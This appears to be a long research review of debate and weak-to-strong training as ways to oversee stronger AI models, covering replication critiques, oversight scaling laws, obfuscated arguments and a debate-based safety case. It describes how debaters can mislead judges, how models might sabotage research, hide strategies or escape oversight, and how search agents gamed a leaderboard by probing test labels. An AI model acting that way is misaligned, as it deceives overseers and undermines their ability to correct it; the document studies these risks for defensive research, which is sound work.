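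Lang and colleagues describe a "significant gap" between ensembles of three and four members but give no margins of error, number of runs or statistical test. The Burns and colleagues code prints a standard error next to every accuracy, so Lang and colleagues could easily have reported at least the sampling error. The code also defaults to seed 0, which may be why the Qwen-14B ceilings in the two papers by Lang, Huang and Li match to the decimal on SciQ and BoolQ (93.4% and 89.9%). If so, the match doesn't show how much the ceiling would vary with another seed.

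Lang and colleagues chose the best of four ensemble sizes by test accuracy on SciQ and AnthropicHH, which can bias the results in debate's favor. If four settings are equally good and their scores vary independently by about 0.5 points, the highest will look about 0.5 points better than it is, on average. The main results on SciQ, where debate gained most, come from the same test set. BoolQ and CosmosQA weren't used to choose the ensemble size, so their gains of 0.7 and 0.6 points are probably fairer estimates.

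Burns and colleagues were more careful about this. They also looked at correct answers while developing their methods, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. SciQ has a validation set of 1,000 questions that the released code never loads, and it could have been used to choose the ensemble size.

### Missing comparisons

Apart from the debate supervisor's accuracy, the most important missing result is for an ensemble whose members read no debates. The finetune ensemble doesn't fill this gap because all its members read transcripts. Ensembles can help a lot without any arguments. Cui and colleagues' five weak models produced a student that scored 83.2% on SciQ, against 77.5% for a student trained by Pythia-1.4B alone. The best single supervisor matched the five, but someone without the correct answers wouldn't know which one it was.

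There is also no baseline that uses as much computation as the debates, which took about 140,000 generations on SciQ. Elasky and colleagues ran this kind of control and found that a second consultant did not help, but their judges were not trained on the task.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio, which helps decide how to use a limited supply of correct answers. It divides the error of a strong model trained directly on those answers by the error of the weak-to-strong student, counting only the error above the lowest achievable level for each. If the ratio is below 1, it is better to skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model directly on the answers.

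In the debate study, the ratio is almost certainly below 1. The weak models trained on correct answers for half of the data. A Qwen-14B trained on that half should score about as well as the strong ceiling, which also trained on correct answers for half of the data (the same half, in the main script of the released code). On SciQ, the ceiling scored 93.4% and the debate student scored 92.6%. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, since the correct answers only stand in for a human supervisor's competence, but the procedure isn't yet a practical way to use 10,000 correct labels.

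The results tables also lack a score for Qwen-14B prompted without finetuning, which makes the finetuned student's score hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues included this baseline on seven language datasets, and for their largest models, a prompt with five solved examples was competitive with finetuning on many of them. On chess puzzles, some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

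### A replication that would settle it

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the debate study. Sang et al. ran their experiment earlier, with an untrained judge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* repeats the ceilings with other supervisors but has no debates. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. study judges but do not train a student on a weak model's labels.

A convincing replication would cross debate and averaging, testing each with and without the other. The table shows the SciQ accuracies that Lang and colleagues have published for such a design. The last row is an added condition with matched computation.

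| What the weak models read | One weak model | Four weak models, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 91.5 | missing |
| Debate transcripts | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| The same amount of unopposed text | missing | missing |

For the last row, Qwen-14B could write background notes like those that helped Sang and colleagues' weak supervisor, without knowing the proposed answer. Each weak model would read three notes instead of three debate turns. If the four models that read notes produced a student that reached 92.6%, the exchange between the debaters would be unnecessary. If four models that read only the question did so, the strong model's text would be unnecessary too.

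In every cell, the replication should score the supervisor and the student on the same test questions. The single weak model can be one of the four weak models in its row, so each repetition on a dataset takes 12 weak models, six students and one ceiling model, or 19 finetuning runs. Each repetition on SciQ also takes about 300,000 generations, including those for the test questions. Each repetition needs new debates, because reusing one set would hide the variation that comes from the debates.

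The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the student's accuracy varies between runs. If its standard deviation is σ points, detecting a difference of one point takes about 2 × 7.85 × σ² repetitions, which is 13 for σ = 0.9 and 3 for σ = 0.4. The plain condition takes less compute because it needs no debates, so σ can be estimated there before running the other conditions.

The replication should also fix the number of turns and the size of the ensemble in advance, or choose them on validation questions. It also needs models and tasks with a wider gap between supervisor and ceiling. If that gap is at least ten points, a one-point error would move the PGR by no more than 0.1.

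### What to report

Most of the doubts about the 2025 results would disappear if the next study of this kind reported the following.

- The number of test items that each model answered. The released code applies its length limit to test items too, so a supervisor that reads transcripts could face a shorter and easier test than its student. Comparisons should use only the items that all the models answered.
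- The accuracy of every supervisor, student and ceiling, with the number of runs and the variation between them.
- For each comparison of two students, how many questions only the first got right and how many only the second did.
- Two PGRs, one measured from the plain supervisor and one from the supervisor that made the labels, both calculated from accuracies averaged over runs. If the ceiling is close to guessing, leave the PGR out.
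- How often the student agrees with its supervisor, separately for items that the supervisor got right and wrong. Burns and colleagues use this to measure how much a student copies mistakes.
- The test loss as well as the accuracy. The loss uses the model's probabilities and so contains more information per question. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, the student's loss was below its supervisor's on all four datasets, but accuracy held up or improved consistently on only three.
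- Every decision that relied on correct answers, including when to stop training. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping at the true peak gave a PGR ten percentage points higher than stopping according to the weak labels, which is the only option when nobody knows the answers.
- The number of generations and finetuning runs behind each result, so that readers can tell whether a cheaper method had the same chance.

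## Widening the gap between supervisor and student

Lang and colleagues' strong model had only twice as many parameters as its supervisor. Researchers usually measure such gaps in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of pretraining compute. If two models are pretrained on the same amount of text, a twofold difference in size is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, while Burns and colleagues' experiments covered about seven.

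The gap that matters in practice probably lies between these. In December 2023 Leike set the target at models less than about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, a figure he called a rough educated guess, and put superintelligence at more than ten. He thought that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one order. Another one or two could come from people's ability to judge better work than they can produce. OpenAI had measured this difference at two to three orders for its InstructGPT workers. Debate and other oversight methods would then have to cover the remaining one or two.

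On that estimate, debate has to work when the student has ten to a hundred times the compute of its supervisor. Lang and colleagues list their narrow gap as a limitation and suggest trying larger models, such as Qwen2-72B, which would widen the gap to about one order of magnitude if Qwen-7B remained the supervisor. They also note that their two models differ only in size, whereas future models may be better at reasoning and planning too.

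No experiment has tested the whole procedure across a wide gap between supervisor and student. Some have trained students on weak labels without debate, and others have had weak judges read debates without using those judges to train a student.

### Weaker supervisors and stronger students

The gap can widen because the supervisor gets weaker or because the student gets stronger, and Burns and colleagues found that these have different effects. The table shows how each affected the PGR with plain finetuning.

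| Task | Weaker supervisor | Stronger student | Size of the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Falls | Rises | Above 20% even at very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Falls to about zero | Falls | Above 40% at narrow gaps |
| Preferences between ChatGPT responses | Low throughout | Roughly constant | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

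The "stronger student" column matters most, because human supervisors will stay about as capable as they are while models improve. Its results are good for the language datasets but bad for chess, where a larger student recovered a smaller share of a larger gap. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports mixed results for models trained on preferences. Gains were larger when supervisor and student both had 7 billion parameters than when the supervisor had 1.5 billion, but they were also larger for larger students.

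If PGR stays the same as the gap between supervisor and student widens, the student falls further short of what it could do. A student that recovers half of a 10-point gap ends up 5 points short, and one that recovers half of a 40-point gap ends up 20 points short. For an assistant that writes code nobody can check, this shortfall matters more than PGR.

The choice of training method also matters more at wide gaps. At the widest gap, the confidence loss roughly tripled the median PGR on the language datasets, from about 25%, but it didn't help in Lang and colleagues' experiments. So debate may be useful mainly when the supervisor is nearly as good as the student, and the confidence loss mainly when the gap is wide. Nobody has tested the two together at a wide gap.

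Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without preference labels, also added 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR on the preference task. Also stopping training at the best point brought the total to 30% to 40%, but finding that point required correct answers.

### Weak judges of much stronger debaters

In the debate procedure, a stronger student is also a stronger debater. This could help, since the arguments should contain more that the supervisor doesn't know, or it could hurt if the supervisor can no longer follow them.

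A small 2024 experiment, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, favors the hopeful view. It used difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and law. The researchers paired each correct answer with the wrong one that another model found most plausible, and two copies of GPT-4o debated the pair for three turns. They finetuned a weaker judge on 500 of these debates, labeled with the correct answers, and a "blind" judge on the same 500 questions without the debates. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test questions. Each judge saw every debate twice, with the speakers in both orders.

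| What the judge read | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 69.2 | 73.0 |
| Debate between copies of the judge's own base model | 69.8 | 77.7 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.2 | 79.3 |
| The same, keeping the best of four arguments each turn | 75.2 | 79.8 |

Debate helped GPT-3.5 more as a judge when the debaters were stronger. It gained almost nothing from debates between models of its own level, but gained 4 points from GPT-4o's debates, and 6 when the best of four arguments was chosen.

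A finetuned GPT-4o that saw no debate scored 79.8%, which can serve as a rough ceiling, though it was a slightly later release than the debaters. With ordinary debates, the GPT-4o mini judge closed 92% of its gap to that score, while the GPT-3.5 judge, which started further behind, closed 37%.

The GPT-3.5 judge needed finetuning to beat the blind judge, whichever model debated. Finetuning also failed when the training debates came from a mixture of models from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, and the researchers presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates. In Lang and colleagues' method, a supervisor trained on debates from one generation of the strong model may therefore need to be trained again on debates from the next.

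The researchers also reported that a single trained judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. A commenter objected that the judge had trained on GPT-4o debates, so it might have done worse on weaker models' debates only because they were unfamiliar. The objection doesn't affect the table, where the judges outperformed a blind judge trained on the same questions, but it is a good reason not to assume that stronger debaters always make a judge more accurate. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, an untrained judge with four billion parameters gained nothing from a much larger model's criticism.

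In their 2026 debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues widened the gap by weakening the judge. The handicapped judge could not reason before answering. Without a critic, the model in training learned to fool it faster than it fooled the normal judge. With a critic, the handicapped judge's verdicts still got worse faster than the normal judge's. Letting the model answer its critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. In that version, the handicapped judge's verdicts started out worse but deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than how good the judge is at the start.

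In that experiment, the student also overtook its judge. The normal judge solved 66.7% of the problems alone. The student began slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7% with debate, against a ceiling of 77.3%. The PGR is 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without the critic, measured from the supervisor's own accuracy as Lang and colleagues do. The paper's own figure of 45% is measured from the peak of the student that had no critic. The gap between the judge's accuracy and the ceiling is only about 11 points, though.

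### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will fare at gaps that nobody can yet test. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to get past it, and rate both players with the Elo system from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

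P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_model − E_overseer) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues give each language model two ratings for a given game, one for how well it oversees and one for how well it evades oversight. They measure its general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They then fit lines to find how much each game rating rises per point of general ability. In principle these lines are flat at both ends, because a very weak model can't play at all and a very strong one may already play perfectly.

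The table below shows the results for the four games. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the model is 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of a more capable model | Effect of a more capable overseer | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer by discussion | Evades better | Oversees better, and gains faster | 13.5% |
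| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds | None | Oversees better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Evades better | Small | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | None | Oversees better | 9.4% |

Debate seems to win easily, and Engels and colleagues give a sensible reason. More capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge, presumably because the debater with the true answer improved along with its opponent. More capable judges, however, judged better. An oversight method with both properties should hold up as models improve.

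But Wargames had the same two properties and came last. The bigger difference, which Engels and colleagues point out, is that a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other three games. Debate's 51.7% is 1.7 points better than tossing a coin, so it is closer to evidence that the judge has stopped learning anything from the debate than to evidence that a judge can supervise a much stronger debater.

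Success fell in all four games as the gap grew, and debate's curve levelled off near 50%. Some of these curves measure something other than oversight. In the code game, for instance, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoored programs ran properly, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models in the study had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap Engels and colleagues could observe was 274 points. Each debate dataset supplied only 20 questions. Judges improved with general ability on three of the four datasets, but on BoolQ, which Lang and colleagues also used, the performance of both judges and debaters stayed mostly flat as general ability rose. The judges could not read the source articles and had not been trained on debates.

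### Crossing a wide gap in small steps

If oversight works over narrow gaps but fails over wide ones, one response is to split a wide gap into narrow ones. A person supervises a slightly stronger model, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and Engels and colleagues call it nested scalable oversight.

The best experimental support comes from chess, where plain training worked well only over small gaps. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, and trained each model on labels from the one below it. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously flattened out. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language datasets and didn't help at all with preferences. This fits the earlier table, where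 a wider gap had not lowered PGR on those two tasks, so smaller steps had little decline to reverse.

A simple calculation shows why the steps could work. Suppose each step up in model size raises the strong ceiling by *g* points, and each student recovers a share *R* of the distance from its supervisor to its own ceiling. A student's shortfall from its ceiling is then

new shortfall = (1 − R) × (old shortfall + g)

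After several steps the shortfall settles at *g* × (1 − *R*) / *R*. With *g* = 3 and *R* = 0.44, the PGR of Lang and colleagues' plain student on SciQ, that is 3.8 points. With their debate student's PGR of 0.76, it is about 0.9. A single jump over ten such steps with *R* = 0.44 would leave the student 16.8 points short. On these assumptions, the shortfall doesn't keep growing even though each step is imperfect, because each student corrects some of the previous one's errors. A better method at each step reduces the shortfall throughout the chain.

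The assumption that *R* stays constant is questionable. After a few steps, the remaining label errors are those that several models in a row failed to correct, which are probably the easiest for the next model to copy. Neighbouring models in a chain are also likely to be similar, which tends to make the weaker one a less useful teacher.

Engels and colleagues model the chain more harshly. Every step has to succeed, and one failure ruins everything above it. When both players' game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, the chance that a chain of *n* steps succeeds is

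P = [1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400)]^(−n)

Here *D* is the total gap in general ability, and *A* is the overseer's advantage, meaning how far its game rating exceeds that of an opponent with the same general ability. A gap of 800 points gives these results.

| Overseer's advantage (A) | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
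| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Small steps help only in games that favor the overseer. In an even game, the overseer has at best a 50% chance of winning each step, however small, so each added step brings at least a 50% chance of failure. Even when the overseer has an 800-point advantage, the best chain in the table fails 12% of the time.

The two calculations give different results because they describe different failures. The next student can dilute ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a science question. A model that deliberately misleads its supervisor and then becomes the supervisor itself is closer to the failure in the second calculation. Engels and colleagues also assume that the steps are independent, though they acknowledge that a failure at one step could make failure at the next more or less likely.

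Lang and colleagues' procedure could form one link of such a chain. The student from one round would supervise the next and read debates between copies of a model one size larger, so each judge would face debaters only slightly stronger than itself. Four orders of magnitude would take about 13 twofold steps, each with its own debates and finetuning. Each supervisor would also have to learn to judge debates, which in the published procedure takes thousands of correct answers, and people can't provide those once the questions are too hard for them. A chain would need another way to train its judges, such as training them only on questions that people can still answer and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones.

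### Searching for better methods by machine

The automated search that Anthropic described in April 2026 covered a wider gap than Lang and colleagues did. Its student had eight times as many parameters as its supervisor (about 0.9 orders of magnitude) and came from a newer generation of Qwen models. AI agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, and two human researchers reached 0.23. The search cost about $18,000.

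The agents might have found debate if it were the best way to handle such a gap. The full account by Wen and colleagues describes five of the agents' methods.

| Method | PGR | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolution | 0.93 | Looks for a direction in the strong model's internal state that separates true from false, gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent. Averages 16 students. |
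| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Estimates when the supervisor tends to be wrong, and combines its labels with the strong model's own first guesses. |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Trains only on the half of the weak labels that best fit the way the strong model groups the examples. |
| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is surest of, then on all of them. |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels that the strong model finds hardest to learn. |

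None of these methods uses debate. The first uses an ensemble of students, each trained with a different random seed, rather than an ensemble of supervisors. This is nearly the reverse of Lang and colleagues' design, and it does not correct the labels' shared mistakes. The method that scored 0.97 is not among the five. Wen and colleagues sorted all of the agents' ideas into eleven families, which included "ensemble" but not debate.

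The method closest to debate in the study was one of the human researchers' baselines, which used reinforcement learning to train the strong student to write critiques that would help the weak supervisor. No human-tuned baseline got above 0.23 on the chat data. This isn't strong evidence against debate, because a supervisor with half a billion parameters may be too weak to use a critique at all. Wen and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning mostly failed on models this small and might work on larger ones.

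The agents' scores also call for some caution, because unlimited submissions in effect let the agents tune on the test set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best student and used it to train the next. Others worked out the correct labels of individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the PGR. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks. The best method's result of 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on the mathematics data.

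The production-scale trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gained half a point, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it used the posterior-labels method, which had a PGR of 0.78. That method needs the strong model's first guesses to be informative, and on the production data the model's preferences between two responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model too simply, since it had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

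That failure points to a feature that most of the successful methods share. They get their gains by drawing on what the strong model already knows, and they do well where that knowledge is easy to elicit. It is unclear whether a superhuman model's knowledge will be easy to elicit.

### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between their experiments and the real problem. Both would make weak-to-strong training look better in experiments than it will be in practice, and both also apply to the debate study.

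A student does badly if it learns to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. In these experiments that is fairly hard to do, because the strong model's pretraining didn't teach it to predict the errors of a smaller language model, and larger students copied fewer of those errors. But pretraining on human text largely teaches a model to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. A superhuman model may therefore learn to predict what a person would say as easily as what is correct, and predicting the person would fit human labels better. In that case, the encouraging trend on the language datasets, where PGR rose with the student's size, could reverse.

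Debate might make the strong model either less or more likely to imitate its weak supervisor. If debate corrects a person's misconceptions, fewer of their labels will match what the model expects an unaided person to say. If arguments sway people in predictable ways, the model has another human pattern to learn.

The other difference is that the pretraining data already contains human answers. Burns and colleagues give SciQ as an example, because their models had very likely seen similar science questions and answers in pretraining. SciQ is also the dataset on which debate gained the most. Weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down, and a debater defending the electromagnet could draw on many textbook explanations. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may not come from human text. The model might acquire it through reinforcement learning, for example,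 without ever seeing it put into words, which could make it harder to elicit with labels and to explain to a judge.

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a modern vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers, at least for recognising objects in pictures. An equivalent test for debate would need a strong model to explain something it knows but has never read an explanation of.

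Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and student had similar designs and training data, so a human judge might fail in ways that the experiment can't show. They respond that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a judge that resembles its student is realistic. But a person still has to supervise the first model, so the problem remains there.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the differences matter by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. Children make human mistakes, which the models have had plenty of practice predicting, and adults could still mark the answers.

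## When the strong models argue to mislead

In Lang and colleagues' debates, a copy of Qwen-14B defended a false answer whenever its prompt told it to, and the other copy presumably defended the true answer as well as it could. Neither had a goal that depended on which answer won. Developers need oversight most for models that might have such goals. Such a model could argue skilfully for a false answer to make people believe it, or argue badly for a true one. Nobody seems to have run the procedure with debaters like that, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical results about idealised debates.

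### What an ideal debate can settle

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they worked out how much it could, in theory, widen the range of questions a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and they gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can settle depends on how much help it gets.

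| Help from the strong models | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One model gives an answer with evidence | Those whose answers it can check | NP |
| One model makes a case and another replies once | Those where the right case survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| Two models debate, with more turns for longer questions | Those a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

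PSPACE is an enormous class of problems. A computer can try every combination of 300 yes/no choices while storing little more than the current combination, but this takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an ideal debate, a judge that could never do this search would still reach the right answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes in very large ranges, but a small range is enough. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and Bob disputes it.

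1. Alice has to split her total. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the range from 15 to 16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. Bob disputes 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

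If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of its two halves is wrong too, so she can move her lie but never get rid of it. The judge only adds small numbers and checks one number for factors. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take 30 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends this idea to any question that a debate can settle. For each such question, there is a debate where the number of steps the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps.

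Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real models to play perfectly. Several of the assumptions could fail with human judges and trained models:

- **The judge gets the last step right.** People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to dislodge it.
- **Training reaches the best strategies and stays there.** Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents become honest and then forget how to expose lies. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.
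- **A false conclusion contains a false step.** This breaks down when chance is involved. If Alice predicts that 100 coin tosses will all land heads, each toss is plausible by itself, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Bob can't point to a toss that is impossible.
- **Bob knows where the lie is.** In the prime example, he knew at every round which half to dispute.

The original proposal also let the agents choose what to argue, so both could defend the same answer, and training did not deliberately reward either for deceiving the judge. Lang and colleagues instead assign each debater a side. This is harmless while the debaters are not trained to win, but adding that training would reward one debater in every pair for making a falsehood convincing.

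### A flaw that nobody can find

In experiments with people at OpenAI, Beth Barnes found that Bob's knowledge was a real problem. Irving, who had hired her, described the experiments on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026. Pairs of people argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and fixed them one after another, until she found one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right. Its conclusion was false, but neither debater could find the mistake. The honest one could only say there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw ought to be able to point it out.

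This is the obfuscated arguments problem. An example that Barnes gave, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, discuss in detail, is again about primes. Take a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. (The security of the RSA encryption system depends on this.)

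Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one claim is false, but he would have to find the factor to identify it, so he can only challenge a range at random. In 99 cases out of 100 he picks a true claim, everything Alice says about that range holds up, and she wins because the judge has seen her argument survive the best attack Bob could make.

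A judge could run the Miller-Rabin test here too, but there may be no such test for a long research report or a large program. The honest debater might have good reason to doubt the conclusion, for example because it conflicts with other results, and still be unable to find the faulty step.

One earlier solution required the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. But for a large program, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection in advance.

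Lang and colleagues' experiments could hardly have produced an argument too long to check, because each debate was three short turns about a school science question. In forum comments, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since Barnes's have been too underpowered to detect this problem.

### Making the liar find the error

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument.

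In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the 100 claims is 99% likely to be true, and that there is no chance of all of them being true together. Suppose Alice picks one claim and says that 99% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If it is the false one, she loses 0.99. She doesn't know which claim is false, so on average she gets

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying that 99% is too high also gives her zero on average. To do better, she would need some idea of where the factor is, but then Bob, who can use somewhat more computation than she does, could work it out too and adjust his estimates.

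The full protocol runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favors her answer.
2. Alice splits the disputed claim into a few subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the disputed claim is too high, about right or too low.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
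4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and this determines whether the disputed claim counts as true. Alice gains or loses the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she got the direction right.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

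The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the human verdict counts most. This protects an honest Alice from a Bob who lies about his probabilities. At some point his estimates have to contradict each other or the human verdict, and Alice then gains more than everything she lost before.

An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, suppose each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being flipped. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

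Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Flipping 50 of the 200 positive results removes the majority. If those 50 are picked at random, each positive result has a one in four chance of being flipped, but the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 300 steps that all have to hold, flipping any one step breaks the argument. If that step is picked at random, each step has only a 1/300 chance of being flipped, so ρ is 300. Arguments that pool a lot of evidence are therefore much better suited to this protocol than long chains of deduction.

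If Alice's argument isn't stable, she loses on average even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. A supervisor would miss some true answers, but an honest Bob would still beat a dishonest Alice. The amount of work Bob has to do is a more practical limitation. In the proof, it grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so the splits have to be small. The protocol takes less work than checking the entire argument only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

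The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who then joined the paper found and corrected the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Irving, who worked on the protocol, still told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

### Whether models could learn to play well

Even if a winning strategy exists, models might not find it in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a setting where questions arrive one at a time. For each question, a proposer suggests an answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge decides whether the debate proved the answer. At the start, the debaters know only a set of possible standards that includes the judge's. They see the judge's verdicts but never the correct answers. The paper counts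 how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

Lechner and colleagues found problems that debaters can't learn when each is trying to beat the other, but can learn with a fixed number of mistakes when they cooperate. Cooperating debaters can arrange their arguments so that the judge's verdict is informative, while a debater who only wants to win has no reason to. This is awkward for debate as a safety method. Irving and colleagues made the game competitive because two agents with a shared reward might agree on statements that sound consistent but are both false. Lechner and colleagues avoid this danger by assuming that their cooperating debaters want to get the answer right, which developers can't assume about an untrustworthy model.

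They also studied judges who make mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a model gets a label after each prediction, a good method's error rate approaches the share of wrong labels. In debate, the judge's mistakes can do much more harm. For any number *d* above 1, there are problems where the learner makes at most *d* mistakes in total with a perfect judge, but a number at least proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs *k* times. With *d* = 10 and a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates, the learner could be wrong on roughly 10% of questions, give or take a constant factor, and more practice wouldn't lower that rate.

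This worst case concerns debaters that learn from verdicts, which Lang and colleagues' debaters don't do. It matters more for anyone who also wants to train the debaters against the weak supervisor, which got one in ten SciQ questions wrong before it read any debates.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out how these pieces might fit together in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the agent discusses research with the staff but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like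 a research paper. The staff then reset the datacentre. The agent trains through debate before and during this work.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the model is in use.
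4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to work where no single mistake is disastrous. Suppose 1% of 1,000 research answers are misleading. A company can probably tolerate ten wasted days of work, but not one answer that persuades somebody to connect the datacentre to the internet. Buhl and colleagues offer ideas for higher-stakes uses, but the sketch doesn't cover them.

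The argument also depends on three assumptions. People's verdicts on the small claims at the end of each debate must be reliable enough to reward correct answers. The debate protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for this. The developer also needs "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would get it more reward. For example, a debater might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it, so training can't reinforce it. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If Alice's reward falls sharply, the two were probably not playing their best before.

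Buhl and colleagues think nobody can make a strong argument of this kind yet, and they say there is no known way to get robust exploration guarantees. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the wider approach. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but the paper argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment. Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly escapes this objection because it includes training during use, but it starts from the argument a developer would like to make instead of a list of hazards.

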